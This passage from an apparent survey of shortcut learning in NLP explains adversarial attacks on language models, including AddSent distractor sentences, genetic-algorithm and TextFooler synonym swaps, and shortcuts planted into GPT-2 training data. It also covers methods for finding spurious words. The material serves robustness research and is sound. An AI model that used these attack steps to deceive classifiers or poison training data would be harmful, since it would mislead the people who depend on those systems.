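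1. The program changes the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. It takes a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a hand-written list. In this case the fake answer is "Central Park".
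3. It combines the two into a statement, using about 50 hand-written rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the grammar, and three others reject any version that is still ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer. The program tries the remaining versions on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

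The average F1 score of sixteen published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. (F1 here gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one.) When Jia and Liang added a randomly chosen approved sentence, without querying the model, the systems still averaged only 46.6. About three quarters of the drop therefore came from the idea that people had built into the procedure, rather than from the search in step 4.

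People coped much better, with crowd workers scoring 92.6 on the original paragraphs and 89.2 with a random added sentence. The four systems that Jia and Liang studied most closely took 96.6 percent of their wrong answers from the added sentence, compared with 27.3 percent for people. Of the questions that one system still got right, 41.5 percent shared a run of four words with the original paragraph, compared with 21.0 percent of those it got wrong. These results fit the suspicion that the systems were matching words, much as the models tested on HANS seemed to do in NLI.

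A second procedure, AddAny, drops the grammar requirement and searches for any ten words that confuse the model, which can take thousands of queries. It cut the four systems' average score from 75.7 to 6.7. AddAny lowered its target's score more than AddSent did, but it revealed less about what the systems had in common, because the gibberish it found was often specific to one system. Word strings that reduced one system's score to 7.6 left the other three between 54 and 61, while AddSent sentences chosen against that same system reduced the others to between 33 and 40.

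Jia and Liang also retrained one system on paragraphs with added sentences, which raised its score under AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the fake answers, the score was only 39.2. The system had apparently learned a new shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

### Synonym attacks

AddSent exposes models that treat two different statements as the same. Synonym attacks test for the opposite fault, where a model changes its answer although the text still means the same. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection. The search needs only the model's predictions and its confidence in them. The program finds synonyms using word vectors, lists of numbers that place words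 with similar uses close together, adjusted to push antonyms apart.

The program starts by making 60 variants of a text, each with one word changed. For each change, it picks a word at random, finds up to eight near neighbours, keeps the four that a language model scores as most natural in context, and uses the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label. If no variant makes the attacked model choose the wrong label, the program pairs up variants, more often choosing those that gave that label a higher probability. It builds a child from each pair by taking each word at random from one parent or the other, then changes another word in the child. It runs for at most 20 generations and may change no more than 20 percent of the words in a review or 25 percent of those in an NLI hypothesis.

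Word substitution succeeded on 97 percent of 1,000 film reviews and 70 percent of 500 SNLI pairs. The two models tested were simpler than BERT and had classified all of these examples correctly before the changes. One review included the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The program replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying" and changed two other words, which switched the prediction from negative to positive.

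Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced a faster attack called TextFooler, which changes one word at a time and starts with the words that matter most. To rank them, the program deletes each word in turn. Let F_Y(X) be the model's probability for the correct label Y on text X, and let X∖w be the text without the word w. If the prediction stays the same, the importance of w is

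I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

If the deletion flips the prediction to another label Z, the program adds the increase in that label's probability:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, ran TextFooler on a review that tells readers to stay away if religious films "aren't your bailiwick". It ends: "otherwise, this could be a passable date film." BERT labelled it negative with 99.1 percent confidence. Suppose that deleting "passable" lowered the probability of "negative" from 0.991 to 0.70. The word's importance would be 0.291. If the deletion lowered it to 0.30 instead, the prediction would flip and the importance would be 0.691 + 0.691 = 1.382. After ranking the words and dropping function words such as "the", the program does the following for each word in order:

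1. It collects up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. (Morris and colleagues give this minimum as 0.5.)
2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech, so only adjectives can replace "passable".
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence, uses a separate network to convert the old and new sentences into vectors, and discards the candidate if the two are not similar enough.
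4. It runs the model on the sentences that are left. If any of them flips the label, the program keeps the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it makes the swap that most reduces the model's confidence in the correct label, and goes on to the next word.

In this case "presentable" passed the filters, and BERT labelled the new sentence positive with 86.6 percent confidence. No other word changed, so the program either tried "passable" first or found no useful replacement for the words ranked above it.

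Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets. The table gives percentages.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, single sentences | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 |
| Film reviews, full length | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 |
| News topics | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 |
| Fake news | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 |
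| SNLI | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5 |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 85.1 | 9.6 | 15.2 |

These figures describe a worst case, because the program queried the model an average of 166 times per film-review sentence and kept a version that it misclassified. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, accuracy on those sentences was still 68.3 percent. The ranking evidently finds words that the model relies on heavily. Those words aren't necessarily shortcuts, since a sentiment classifier ought to rely on words like "riveting".

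### Whether the meaning survives

A flipped prediction is only an error if the original label is still correct. Jin and colleagues had people label 100 sentences from film reviews and 100 SNLI examples before and after the attack. The labels agreed for 92 percent of the film review sentences and 85 percent of the SNLI examples. They conceded that some swaps change the correct label, especially in NLI. For example, "a kid is running" follows from a premise about a kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not.

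Morris and colleagues applied a stricter check to successful attacks by TextFooler on BERT and by Alzantot's program on an older model. The attacks altered film and Yelp reviews. For each combination of attack and dataset, they sampled 100 altered texts and showed each to ten crowd workers next to the original. The workers rated their agreement that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Alzantot's program 2.70, both below the passing mark of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had set.

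Some of the altered reviews clearly no longer mean the same thing. In one, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its prediction from positive to negative, and a human reader might well agree with the new prediction. According to a grammar checker, 50 percent of TextFooler's texts and 32 percent of those from Alzantot's program had more errors than the originals. People shown single sentences from film reviews could tell whether a computer had altered them 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for chance.

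Jin and colleagues reported much higher ratings for meaning, 0.91 out of 1 for film reviews, but they had asked raters whether the two sentences were similar. Morris and colleagues argue that people will call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning.

They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, and it rejects any swap that introduces a grammatical error. They chose the similarity thresholds from people's ratings. The table shows how these changes affected the ratings and the share of attacks on BERT that succeeded.

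| Dataset | Meaning rating, original filters | Meaning rating, strict filters | Success, original filters (%) | Success, strict filters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, full length | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Film reviews, single sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1 | 14.8 |

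The limit on word similarity lowered success rates the most. Without it, they rose back to between 53 and 87 percent. A better search hardly helped. Under the strict filters, the genetic algorithm fooled BERT on 12.0 percent of the single sentences, compared with 10.6 percent for TextFooler's simpler search, and needed about 160 times as many queries. The success rate of a synonym attack therefore depends mainly on which swaps people accept as synonyms.

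Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT and concluded that 96 to 99 percent of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. *Double Perturbation* (2021) reports a more favourable result. When its annotators judged the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym swap, the sentiment stayed the same for 85 percent of the original examples and 71 percent of the altered examples that the program had built.

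These results conflict less than they seem to, because a swap can change the meaning of a review without changing its sentiment. For finding shortcuts, keeping the sentiment label the same matters more than keeping the exact meaning. If a model calls a review positive when every reader calls it negative, it has made an error, even if the swap slightly changed the review's meaning. By that standard, Morris and colleagues' filters are probably too strict. They block the swap of "passable" for "presentable", which few readers would think turns a warning into a recommendation. Still, the original success rates of around 90 percent are far too high to use as error rates, since they include an unknown number of bad substitutions like "sappy motorbikes".

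### From one flip to a rule

Some failures remain even with the strict filters. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped BERT's prediction. BERT might associate "films" with a label in general, or only after "skip the", or the sentence might have been so close to the boundary between the labels that almost any change would have changed the prediction. A single flip is consistent with many rules, so someone has to form a hypothesis and test it on other sentences to choose between them.

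The search makes this harder because it looks for a separate change for each text and stops at the first one that works, so it produces a collection of unrelated swaps. Many of these swaps fail to fool other models. When Jin and colleagues gave full-length film reviews that had fooled BERT to two older networks trained on the same data, those networks still labelled about 85 percent of them correctly. If the attack had mostly exploited patterns in the training data that all three models had learned, more of its examples would probably have fooled the older networks. More examples did fool other models on SNLI, where those models' accuracy was between 55 and 58 percent.

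Simple properties of the wording may not explain the failures either. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) compares two groups of paraphrased questions, those that made the small language model Qwen2.5-3B fail and those that did not. The groups overlapped heavily in length and in the depth of their grammatical structure.

A search can come closer to identifying a rule if it has to find one change that works on many texts. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes such a search on a fact-checking model. The program looked for "universal triggers", words that change the model's verdict when placed in front of any claim of a given class. Of the 18 best triggers, 8 were negation words such as "nothing" and "nobody". This pattern is easy to see, and it resembles the one that Poliak and colleagues found by counting words in SNLI. But adding "nobody" to a claim can also change whether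 the claim is true, so here too the original label may no longer be correct.

### Rewording and newer models

Recent work on large language models mostly tests rewording without searching for the worst case. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They kept only paraphrases that passed two automatic checks for equivalent meaning, and human annotators agreed with the result for 92 to 98 percent of about 1,250 sampled pairs. They tested 13 models, the newest from the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 families.

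Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, but many individual results changed, in both directions. Faghih and colleagues took GPT-4.1's most common result across all wordings of each question in SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions. Accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points, but the result differed from the one for the original wording on 14 percent of questions. On school mathematics problems, the figure was 3 percent. On the factual benchmarks, these changes include switches to or from declining to answer, which counts as a separate result. The smallest Qwen 3 model got no SimpleQA question right in its original wording, yet its result changed on 9 percent of them.

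In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) compared synonym swaps with changes in sentence structure on 23 models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, synonym swaps lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average, and changes in sentence structure lowered it by 1.64. GPT-5-mini lost 9.3 points with synonym swaps and 1.8 with restructured sentences. Kostić and colleagues infer that the models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract linguistic competence.

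Morris and colleagues' objection to TextFooler also applies here. A language model made the swaps, and Kostić and colleagues report no human check of them. In their example, a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", which might also make a student who had learned Maslow's term hesitate. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of a language model that marks students' answers. Synonym swaps reduced the model's reliability more than typos did, but some of the answers it wrongly rejected had changed in meaning or become ungrammatical.

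It is also unclear whether larger models are more robust. *RoParQ* (2025) reports that robustness to paraphrase typically increases with size, and Faghih and colleagues found the same within the Qwen 3 family. Kostić and colleagues saw this pattern on two of their three benchmarks, but on MMLU the larger models lost more accuracy. This may be partly because the smallest models' accuracy was already too low to fall much. One scored 13.3 percent on the original MMLU questions, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, and slightly more after the synonym swaps.

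## Automatic discovery of the words a model relies on

A search for shortcuts produces a readable list of the words that influence a model's predictions across a whole dataset, whereas a synonym attack looks for a change that makes a model err on one text. Wang and colleagues object to the effort that hand-written tests take. They also argue that to deploy a model safely, developers have to look for its weak spots comprehensively, which they can't do with a few hand-picked patterns.

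Their own search of kitchenware reviews returned brand names such as Cuisinart, Pyrex and Zojirushi, along with the word "dehumidifier". Few testers would think to write sentences about dehumidifiers to test a sentiment classifier. But anyone who sees the word on a list can tell that it doesn't express an opinion, and recognising such a word takes much less time than guessing it.

### Counting words and labels

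The simplest search needs only labelled data and no model. Gururangan and colleagues ranked the words in NLI hypotheses by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Suppose the three labels are equally common and a word occurs in 1,000 hypotheses, of which 900 are contradictions, 50 are neutral and 50 are entailed. Contradictions make up 0.9 of the hypotheses with this word but only a third of all hypotheses. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore 2.7, and the PMI is 0.99. A PMI of zero would mean that contradictions are as common among hypotheses with the word as among all hypotheses.

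A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, has a ratio of 3 and would rank above the common word. Gururangan and colleagues prevented this by adding 100 to every count. The one-off word then has counts of 101, 100 and 100 for the three labels, which gives a PMI of almost zero, while the common word's PMI only falls to 0.84. In MNLI, the top words included "some" and "sometimes" for entailment, "because" and "popular" for neutral, and "nothing" for contradiction. Even the most predictive words were fairly rare, which suggests that crowd workers had many different habits and that a tester would have to guess many words to find them.

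PMI cannot separate shortcuts from genuine features. *UNMASK* illustrates this problem on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, which a toxicity filter should use. None named a demographic group that such filters are known to associate with toxicity.

A strong correlation in the data also doesn't prove that a model uses it. In MNLI, "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction, which means the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high with the word as without it. A related pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, has an odds ratio of 10.01. When *UNMASK* tested BERT and RoBERTa, neither relied on this second pattern.

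Wang and Culotta tried to separate genuine words from spurious ones by comparing similar sentences. For each sentence containing a given word, their program looks for the sentence without it that has the most similar surrounding words. It matched "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" with "it works under the direction of kevin". Both come from positive examples, so "spielberg" seems to make no difference. It also matched "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive example, with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one, so "refreshing" probably matters.

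The average difference in label over all such matches estimates the word's effect. Many words have no close match, so Wang and Culotta combined this average with measures of match quality and trained a second classifier on the hand-labelled words. Given one spurious and one genuine word at random, this classifier ranked them correctly between 66 and 82 percent of the time, depending on the dataset. Wang and colleagues wanted a method that didn't need the hand-labelled words.

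### From a model to a list in three steps

Wang and colleagues start from a trained BERT classifier. Their program extracts the words that seem important to the model, removes those that are also important in another dataset, and tests the rest by replacing them. They use the word "Spielberg" as an example.

**Step 1: importance.** BERT puts a marker at the start of each text, and its final layer computes a vector for this marker as a summary of the text. To do so, it assigns each word an attention score, which determines how much that word contributes. The program averages the scores from the layer's parallel attention units to get a single score a for each word, then multiplies it by the model's confidence in its prediction:

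ã = a × p(positive) if the model predicts "positive"

ã = −a × p(negative) if it predicts "negative"

Suppose that "Spielberg" receives an attention score of 0.30 in "Spielberg is a good director" and the model is 95 percent sure that the sentence is positive. The name then scores 0.285 for this sentence. The program averages each word's scores over the dataset, divides the result by the total for the whole vocabulary, and takes the logarithm, which gives I′. A rare word can get a high average by accident, so the program subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the word's count c grows:

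Î = I′ − λ / log(1 + c)

With λ = 4, a word that occurs three times loses 2.89, and a word that occurs 1,000 times loses 0.58. Because I′ is a logarithm, this divides the rare word's importance by 18 and the common word's by 1.8. Negative numbers have no logarithm, so a word whose average has the opposite sign from the total gets no score. The paper doesn't explain how the program handles such words.

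The penalty removes noise, but it may also hide real shortcuts, because a model can learn a shortcut from very few examples. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 on about 25,000 film reviews after planting actors' names in some of them, with each name tied to one label. When only 0.1 percent of the reviews contained a planted name, the names had a significant effect on accuracy. At 1 percent, the model misclassified every test review in which the name pointed to the wrong label.

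**Step 2: comparison with a second dataset.** The program runs the same model on a second dataset, B, and computes importance scores there too. It rescales the scores in each dataset to run from 0 to 1 and subtracts one from the other:

Ĩ = (Î − min Î) / (max Î − min Î)

difference = Ĩ in A − Ĩ in B

Suppose that "Spielberg" scores 0.90 in film reviews and 0.20 in restaurant reviews, while "good" scores 0.95 and 0.93. "Spielberg" moves towards the top of the list because its scores differ by 0.70, and "good" is ruled out because its scores differ by only 0.02. Words such as "ambitious", which reviewers use to praise films but rarely restaurants, also have large differences, so the list still includes words that genuinely express an opinion but suit only one subject.

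In the third step, the program replaces each remaining word with similar words in every sentence that contains it, then compares the model's accuracy before and after. It finds the similar words using word vectors like those used in synonym attacks, the dictionary database WordNet, and DBpedia, a database of facts taken from Wikipedia. For a film director's name, the replacements are the names of other directors, such as Lee, Scott and Cameron. Replacing "delicious" with "tasty" should make little difference, because a good classifier treats both as praise. If the accuracy changes by less than a set threshold, the program considers the word genuine and drops it from the list of possible shortcuts. It keeps "Spielberg" on the list if the model's predictions depend on that particular name.

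"Bread" is a real result from the kitchenware reviews. A customer complained that bread went stale or mouldy in a product that was supposed to keep it fresh, and the model correctly labelled the review negative. When the program replaced "bread" with "loaf", the label changed to positive. The model may have linked "bread" to complaints, or the label may have changed because the new sentence contains the ungrammatical phrase "keep loaf I made fresh". Averaging over many sentences does not remove this doubt, because "loaf" usually needs an article where "bread" doesn't, so the same mistake will recur in many of them. Morris and colleagues' criticism of synonym attacks therefore also applies to this step.

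### How many of the words were shortcuts

Wang and colleagues trained one BERT model on SST-2, a dataset of about 67,000 sentences from film reviews, and ran it on SST-2 and on Yelp reviews. They trained another on 80,000 Amazon reviews of kitchenware and ran it on other kitchenware reviews and on reviews of electronics. They then showed each of the top words after each step to three crowd workers, along with sample sentences, and asked whether the word determined the sentiment. The table shows the share of the top 50 words that the workers confirmed as shortcuts.

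| Dataset | After importance | After comparison | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Yelp | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Kitchen | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On SST-2, the replacement step accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The comparison with Yelp helped little, probably because film critics use words of praise, such as "exhilarating", that restaurant customers don't. Even the final SST-2 list was mostly false alarms. By contrast, buyers of kitchenware and electronics express satisfaction in much the same way, so subtracting one set of scores from the other left mainly product words, and the replacement step had nothing to improve.

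The workers agreed with each other reasonably well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a check on 25 words, they reached the same verdict 84 percent of the time when shown every sentence containing the word instead of five samples.

But the workers judged only what the words mean, not whether the model relied on them, so a random list of kitchen utensils would also have scored close to 1.00. The evidence that the model uses "Pyrex" has to come from the attention scores and the replacements, and Wang and colleagues concede that methods like attention may not accurately reflect how a model works. They repeated the search on SST-2 and Yelp with integrated gradients, an attribution method that measures how the prediction changes as the input is gradually built up from a blank one. The workers confirmed similar shares of the top 50 (0.34 and 0.60), but the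 two methods may have found different words.

Another problem with the Yelp results is that the model was trained on film reviews and never saw a Yelp label. The confirmed words include "burgers", "donuts" and "patio", but the model can't have learned from Yelp that burgers go with praise. It may well give such words too much weight in unfamiliar text, which would be a weakness worth knowing about. That would not be a shortcut in the usual sense, because nobody showed that these words predict sentiment in data like the model's training data.

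The choice of λ also matters more than Wang and colleagues suggest when they call the method "not very sensitive" to it. The top-50 lists for λ = 4 and λ = 10 shared only 56 percent of their words, so a developer who used only one setting would miss many of the words that another setting would report.

### When the second dataset has the same shortcut

The comparison step assumes that a shortcut in one dataset is absent from the other. According to *UNMASK*, this is rarely true when both datasets come from the same kind of annotation. For example, contradictions in both SNLI and MNLI often contain negation. Words like "nothing" would therefore be important in both, and the comparison would classify them as genuine instead of as shortcuts. A developer can avoid this by choosing a dataset collected in a different way, but many tasks don't have one.

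*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) needs no second dataset because it compares which words have vectors close to a given word's vector before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "spielberg" in RoBERTa included "spiegel" and "goldberg". After fine-tuning on SST-2, where 92 percent of the examples containing the name are positive, the classifier treated the name as praise, and its neighbours included "exquisite" and "remarkable".

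To measure this shift, the program takes a word's 100 nearest neighbours before fine-tuning and its 100 nearest neighbours afterwards. It gives each neighbour to a classifier and averages the change in the predicted probability:

spurious score = (1/K) × Σ |f(neighbour i before) − f(neighbour i after)|, with K = 100

Chew and colleagues first tested the score on planted shortcuts. They filtered Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "movie" was negative. The word's score was 67.4 in a model trained on these reviews and 0.09 in one trained on a random sample. The score of "film", which they had not tied to a label, was 0.03 in both. In this test, they judged the neighbours with a classifier trained on unbiased data. A developer looking for unknown shortcuts has no such classifier, so Chew and colleagues used the possibly biased model itself when searching ordinary datasets.

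Annotators confirmed 53 percent of the top 50 words that this method found in SST-2, compared with 32 percent for Wang and colleagues' method. The two studies used different models and different annotators, which weakens the evidence for an improvement. Chew and colleagues describe the precision of the two methods as similar and say the main advantage of theirs is that it needs less data.

### Gendered words and the effect of masking

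Of the tests Wang and colleagues ran, the one on biographies came closest to having a known answer. A BERT model had to decide whether each person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Other researchers had prepared the dataset by removing 90% of the biographies of female surgeons and male non-surgeons, which made gender a good predictor of the label. They had also listed the gendered words that a model should ignore, and 12 of these appeared in the data.

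The search's ten highest-ranked words were "ms.", "mrs.", "she", "her", "he", "reviews", "been", "favorite", "his" and "practices". Six of them are on the list of 12, and the top 50 contained nine. This shows that the search can recover a strong shortcut without being given the list. It is weaker evidence that the search can find subtle shortcuts that nobody suspects, because people had already suspected gendered words and had strengthened the correlation on purpose.

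Wang and colleagues then tried to repair their models by masking shortcuts, so that the models could no longer read them. They masked only words that human annotators had identified as shortcuts, so the repair was not fully automatic. They masked these words in the training texts, the test texts or both. The table shows the accuracy on the biographies in percent.

| Masking | Men | Women | Gap | Overall |
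|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.02 | 99.50 | 5.48 | 97.46 |
| Test texts only | 92.28 | 96.36 | 4.08 | 94.84 |
| Training texts only | 93.26 | 92.40 | 0.86 | 92.66 |
| Both | 94.46 | 99.06 | 4.60 | 97.34 |

Masking the words only in the training texts shrank the accuracy gap between women and men from 5.48 to 0.86 points, mainly because accuracy for women fell from 99.50 to 92.40 percent. Accuracy for men fell slightly too, so neither group gained. Wang and colleagues still conclude that the mitigation makes the model fairer. When the words were masked in both the training and test texts, accuracy hardly changed and most of the gap remained, possibly because other words in the biographies gave the model the same information.

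The gains on reviews were small. Wang and colleagues tested models on a different kind of review from the kind they were trained on, in six combinations. Masking the training texts improved accuracy in four combinations, by at most 1.4 points, made no difference in one and lowered it slightly in one. On kitchenware reviews that contain a shortcut word, the retrained model corrected about a quarter of the original model's errors (if the 0.24 in the paper is a share). But accuracy on all such reviews stayed at 99.15 percent, so the retrained model must have made about as many new errors as it corrected.

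Deleting training examples to remove a shortcut is difficult because it can create the opposite shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if developers removed all contradictions containing "no", the word would remain mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and the model could learn to associate it with those labels.

### Testing whether a rule fails elsewhere

In *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023) object that Wang and colleagues' method doesn't measure how much harm a shortcut does on new data, and that it assumes words genuinely related to the label are harmless. "Good" is genuinely related to positive reviews, but a model that predicts "positive" whenever it sees "good" will mislabel "This movie is not good". The comparison step would discard "good" as a possible shortcut because the word matters in every kind of review.

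They therefore look for rules of the form "if these words are present, predict this label". They apply Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut to these rules, so no person has to judge whether a word is genuinely relevant to the label.

The program finds candidate rules by input reduction. It ranks the words of a text by integrated gradients and masks them one at a time, starting with the least important. When the prediction changes, it goes back one step and records the words still visible, together with the label. In one example, only "don't" and "like" remained before the prediction changed from negative to positive, which gave the rule "don't, like → negative". Unlike a ranking of single words, input reduction can return a combination of words.

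The remaining words aren't always a sensible rule. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced input reduction to show that models stay confident about fragments that people find meaningless. One reading comprehension model gave the same correct answer after they had cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" down to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model had a rule about "did". For this reason, Haraguchi and colleagues test each candidate on other texts that contain the same words. They compute three numbers:

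- Generality: of the out-of-distribution texts that contain the words, the percentage to which the model gives the rule's label. It must be above 50.
- In-distribution accuracy: of the in-distribution texts that contain the words and receive that label from the model, the percentage for which the label is correct. It must be above 70.
- Δ: the model's F1 score on out-of-distribution texts that contain the words, minus its F1 score on all out-of-distribution texts. It must be below −0.05, or −5 on the percentage scale used in the table below.

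They also discard any rule whose words occur in fewer than 100 out-of-distribution texts. For NLI, they tested a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI and used ANLI, a deliberately difficult dataset, as out-of-distribution data. For sentiment, they tested a RoBERTa model trained on tweets and used Amazon reviews. They applied input reduction to 1,000 randomly chosen examples. The table shows the selection of results printed in the paper. The words in the NLI rules come from the hypothesis.

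| Task | Rule | Generality | In-distribution accuracy | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | "never" → contradiction | 80.3 | 99.3 | −9.0 |
| NLI | "not" → contradiction | 55.0 | 94.5 | −55.6 |
| NLI | "soon" → neutral | 64.1 | 100.0 | −6.5 |
| NLI | "is", "always" → neutral | 60.8 | 96.6 | −5.2 |
| Sentiment | "worst" → negative | 97.5 | 81.7 | −25.4 |
| Sentiment | "Excellent" → positive | 96.2 | 100.0 | −7.2 |
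| Sentiment | "Perfect" → positive | 96.0 | 88.6 | −12.9 |
| Sentiment | "poor" → negative | 87.1 | 76.0 | −12.9 |

RoBERTa predicted "contradiction" for 80.3 percent of the ANLI pairs with "never" in the hypothesis. On MNLI, this prediction was right 99.3 percent of the time. The model's F1 score on the ANLI pairs with "never" was nine points below its overall ANLI score of 77.8. The rules for "never" and "not" match what people had found by counting words, which is some evidence that the search works.

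Haraguchi and colleagues present "soon" and "is always" as previously unknown shortcuts. Both fit how crowd workers wrote neutral hypotheses, which was to add something the premise leaves open. A photo caption or short passage rarely establishes whether something will happen soon or is always true.

The evidence for the "soon" and "is always" rules is much weaker than the evidence for negation. Their Δ values only just pass the threshold, and the paper doesn't give the number of ANLI pairs they are based on. If that number was close to the minimum of 100, chance alone could easily produce a difference of five points. The program also tested many candidates, so a few would probably pass by luck. Both rules are worth testing further, but they are not yet established shortcuts.

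The numbers also can't prove that the words cause the errors, because the program never changes the words in the test texts. ANLI pairs with "never" may be harder for some other reason, and a high generality score could partly reflect correct predictions. Despite its faults, the replacement step in Wang and colleagues' method does change the word and observe the result. A tester could combine the two methods by taking a rule such as "soon → neutral" and removing "soon" from hypotheses whose correct label stays the same without it.

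In sentiment analysis, nearly all the reported rules involve words like "worst" and "Excellent", which Wang and colleagues' method is designed to remove. Haraguchi and colleagues explain that many neutral Amazon reviews contain both praise and complaint, as in "I hate the wrapping, but it works pretty well". The model seems to pick up one opinion and ignore the other. They consider such opinion words necessary for the right answer but not sufficient. But "neutral" may mean different things in the two datasets, since a neutral tweet may express no opinion at all. If so, some of the errors would come from the change in labelling and not from a shortcut.

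### The lack of a correct list

Neither group had a complete list of the model's shortcuts against which to check its results for sentiment or NLI. Wang and colleagues' crowd workers could reject false alarms but could not identify shortcuts the search had missed. Haraguchi and colleagues used a stricter definition that removed the need for crowd workers, but they acknowledge that they could not validate their findings. Agreement with earlier studies confirms only shortcuts that people already knew about, which are the least useful ones for an automatic search to find.

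Both methods can only report particular words, so they certainly miss some shortcuts. The overlap rule that HANS tests does not depend on any particular word. For "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", a search could report "doctor" or "paid", but neither word would predict entailment in other pairs. Haraguchi and colleagues leave such abstract patterns to future work. Wang and colleagues suggest adding up attention scores over phrases, but a phrase still consists of particular words. To find the overlap rule, a program must be able to represent a relation between the two sentences.

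## Automatic discovery of patterns larger than a word

In SNLI, "A woman is walking" contradicts the premise "A man is walking". Neither "man" nor "woman" predicts a contradiction by itself, because both words are common under every label. The clue is that one word replaces the other, and a search can find this only if its patterns can represent substitutions. But once a pattern can combine words from two sentences, there are too many patterns for a program to try them all, so it needs a source of plausible candidates. One research group obtained candidates from a grammar, and another had a language model write them as code.

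### Learning a grammar from a dataset

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for building sentences, each of which replaces a symbol with other symbols or with words. In a probabilistic grammar, every rule also has a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for one symbol add up to 1. A tiny example has three symbols:

- SENTENCE → NOUN VERB (1.0)
- NOUN → "dogs" (0.6) or "cats" (0.4)
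- VERB → "run" (0.7) or "sleep" (0.3)

This grammar produces "dogs sleep" with probability 1.0 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The rules that build a sentence form a tree, with SENTENCE at the top and the words at the bottom. If several trees produce the same sentence, its probability is the sum of the trees' probabilities.

For pairs of sentences, *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) used a synchronous grammar, which builds the premise and the hypothesis together from one tree. The bottom of the tree consists of word pairs. For example, man/woman means the premise has "man" where the hypothesis has "woman". Either half can be empty, so green/– means the hypothesis drops "green", and –/tall means it adds "tall".

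Friedman and colleagues illustrate this with the premise "A girl in a green shirt jumps in the air" and the hypothesis "A kid sits in a chair". The most probable tree pairs "girl" with "kid", "jumps" with "sits" and "air" with "chair", and leaves "in a green shirt" unmatched.

Instead of writing the rules by hand, Friedman and colleagues fixed the number of symbols at 96 and had a program adjust the rule probabilities to make the training sentences as probable as possible. This step doesn't use the labels. The symbols have numbers instead of names, but some develop recognisable roles. Symbol 77, for instance, produces pairs of verbs. Because all three labels share one grammar, it is easy to compare what symbol 77 produces under each. Walk/walking is more likely in entailed examples and stand/sits in contradictions.

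The program then finds the most probable tree for each training example and treats every branch that ends in words as a candidate pattern. In the example above, the candidates include girl/kid, "a girl"/"a kid" and "in the air"/"in a chair". There are roughly as many candidates as there are words in the data, which is few enough to test each one. The program ranks them by their mutual information with the label:

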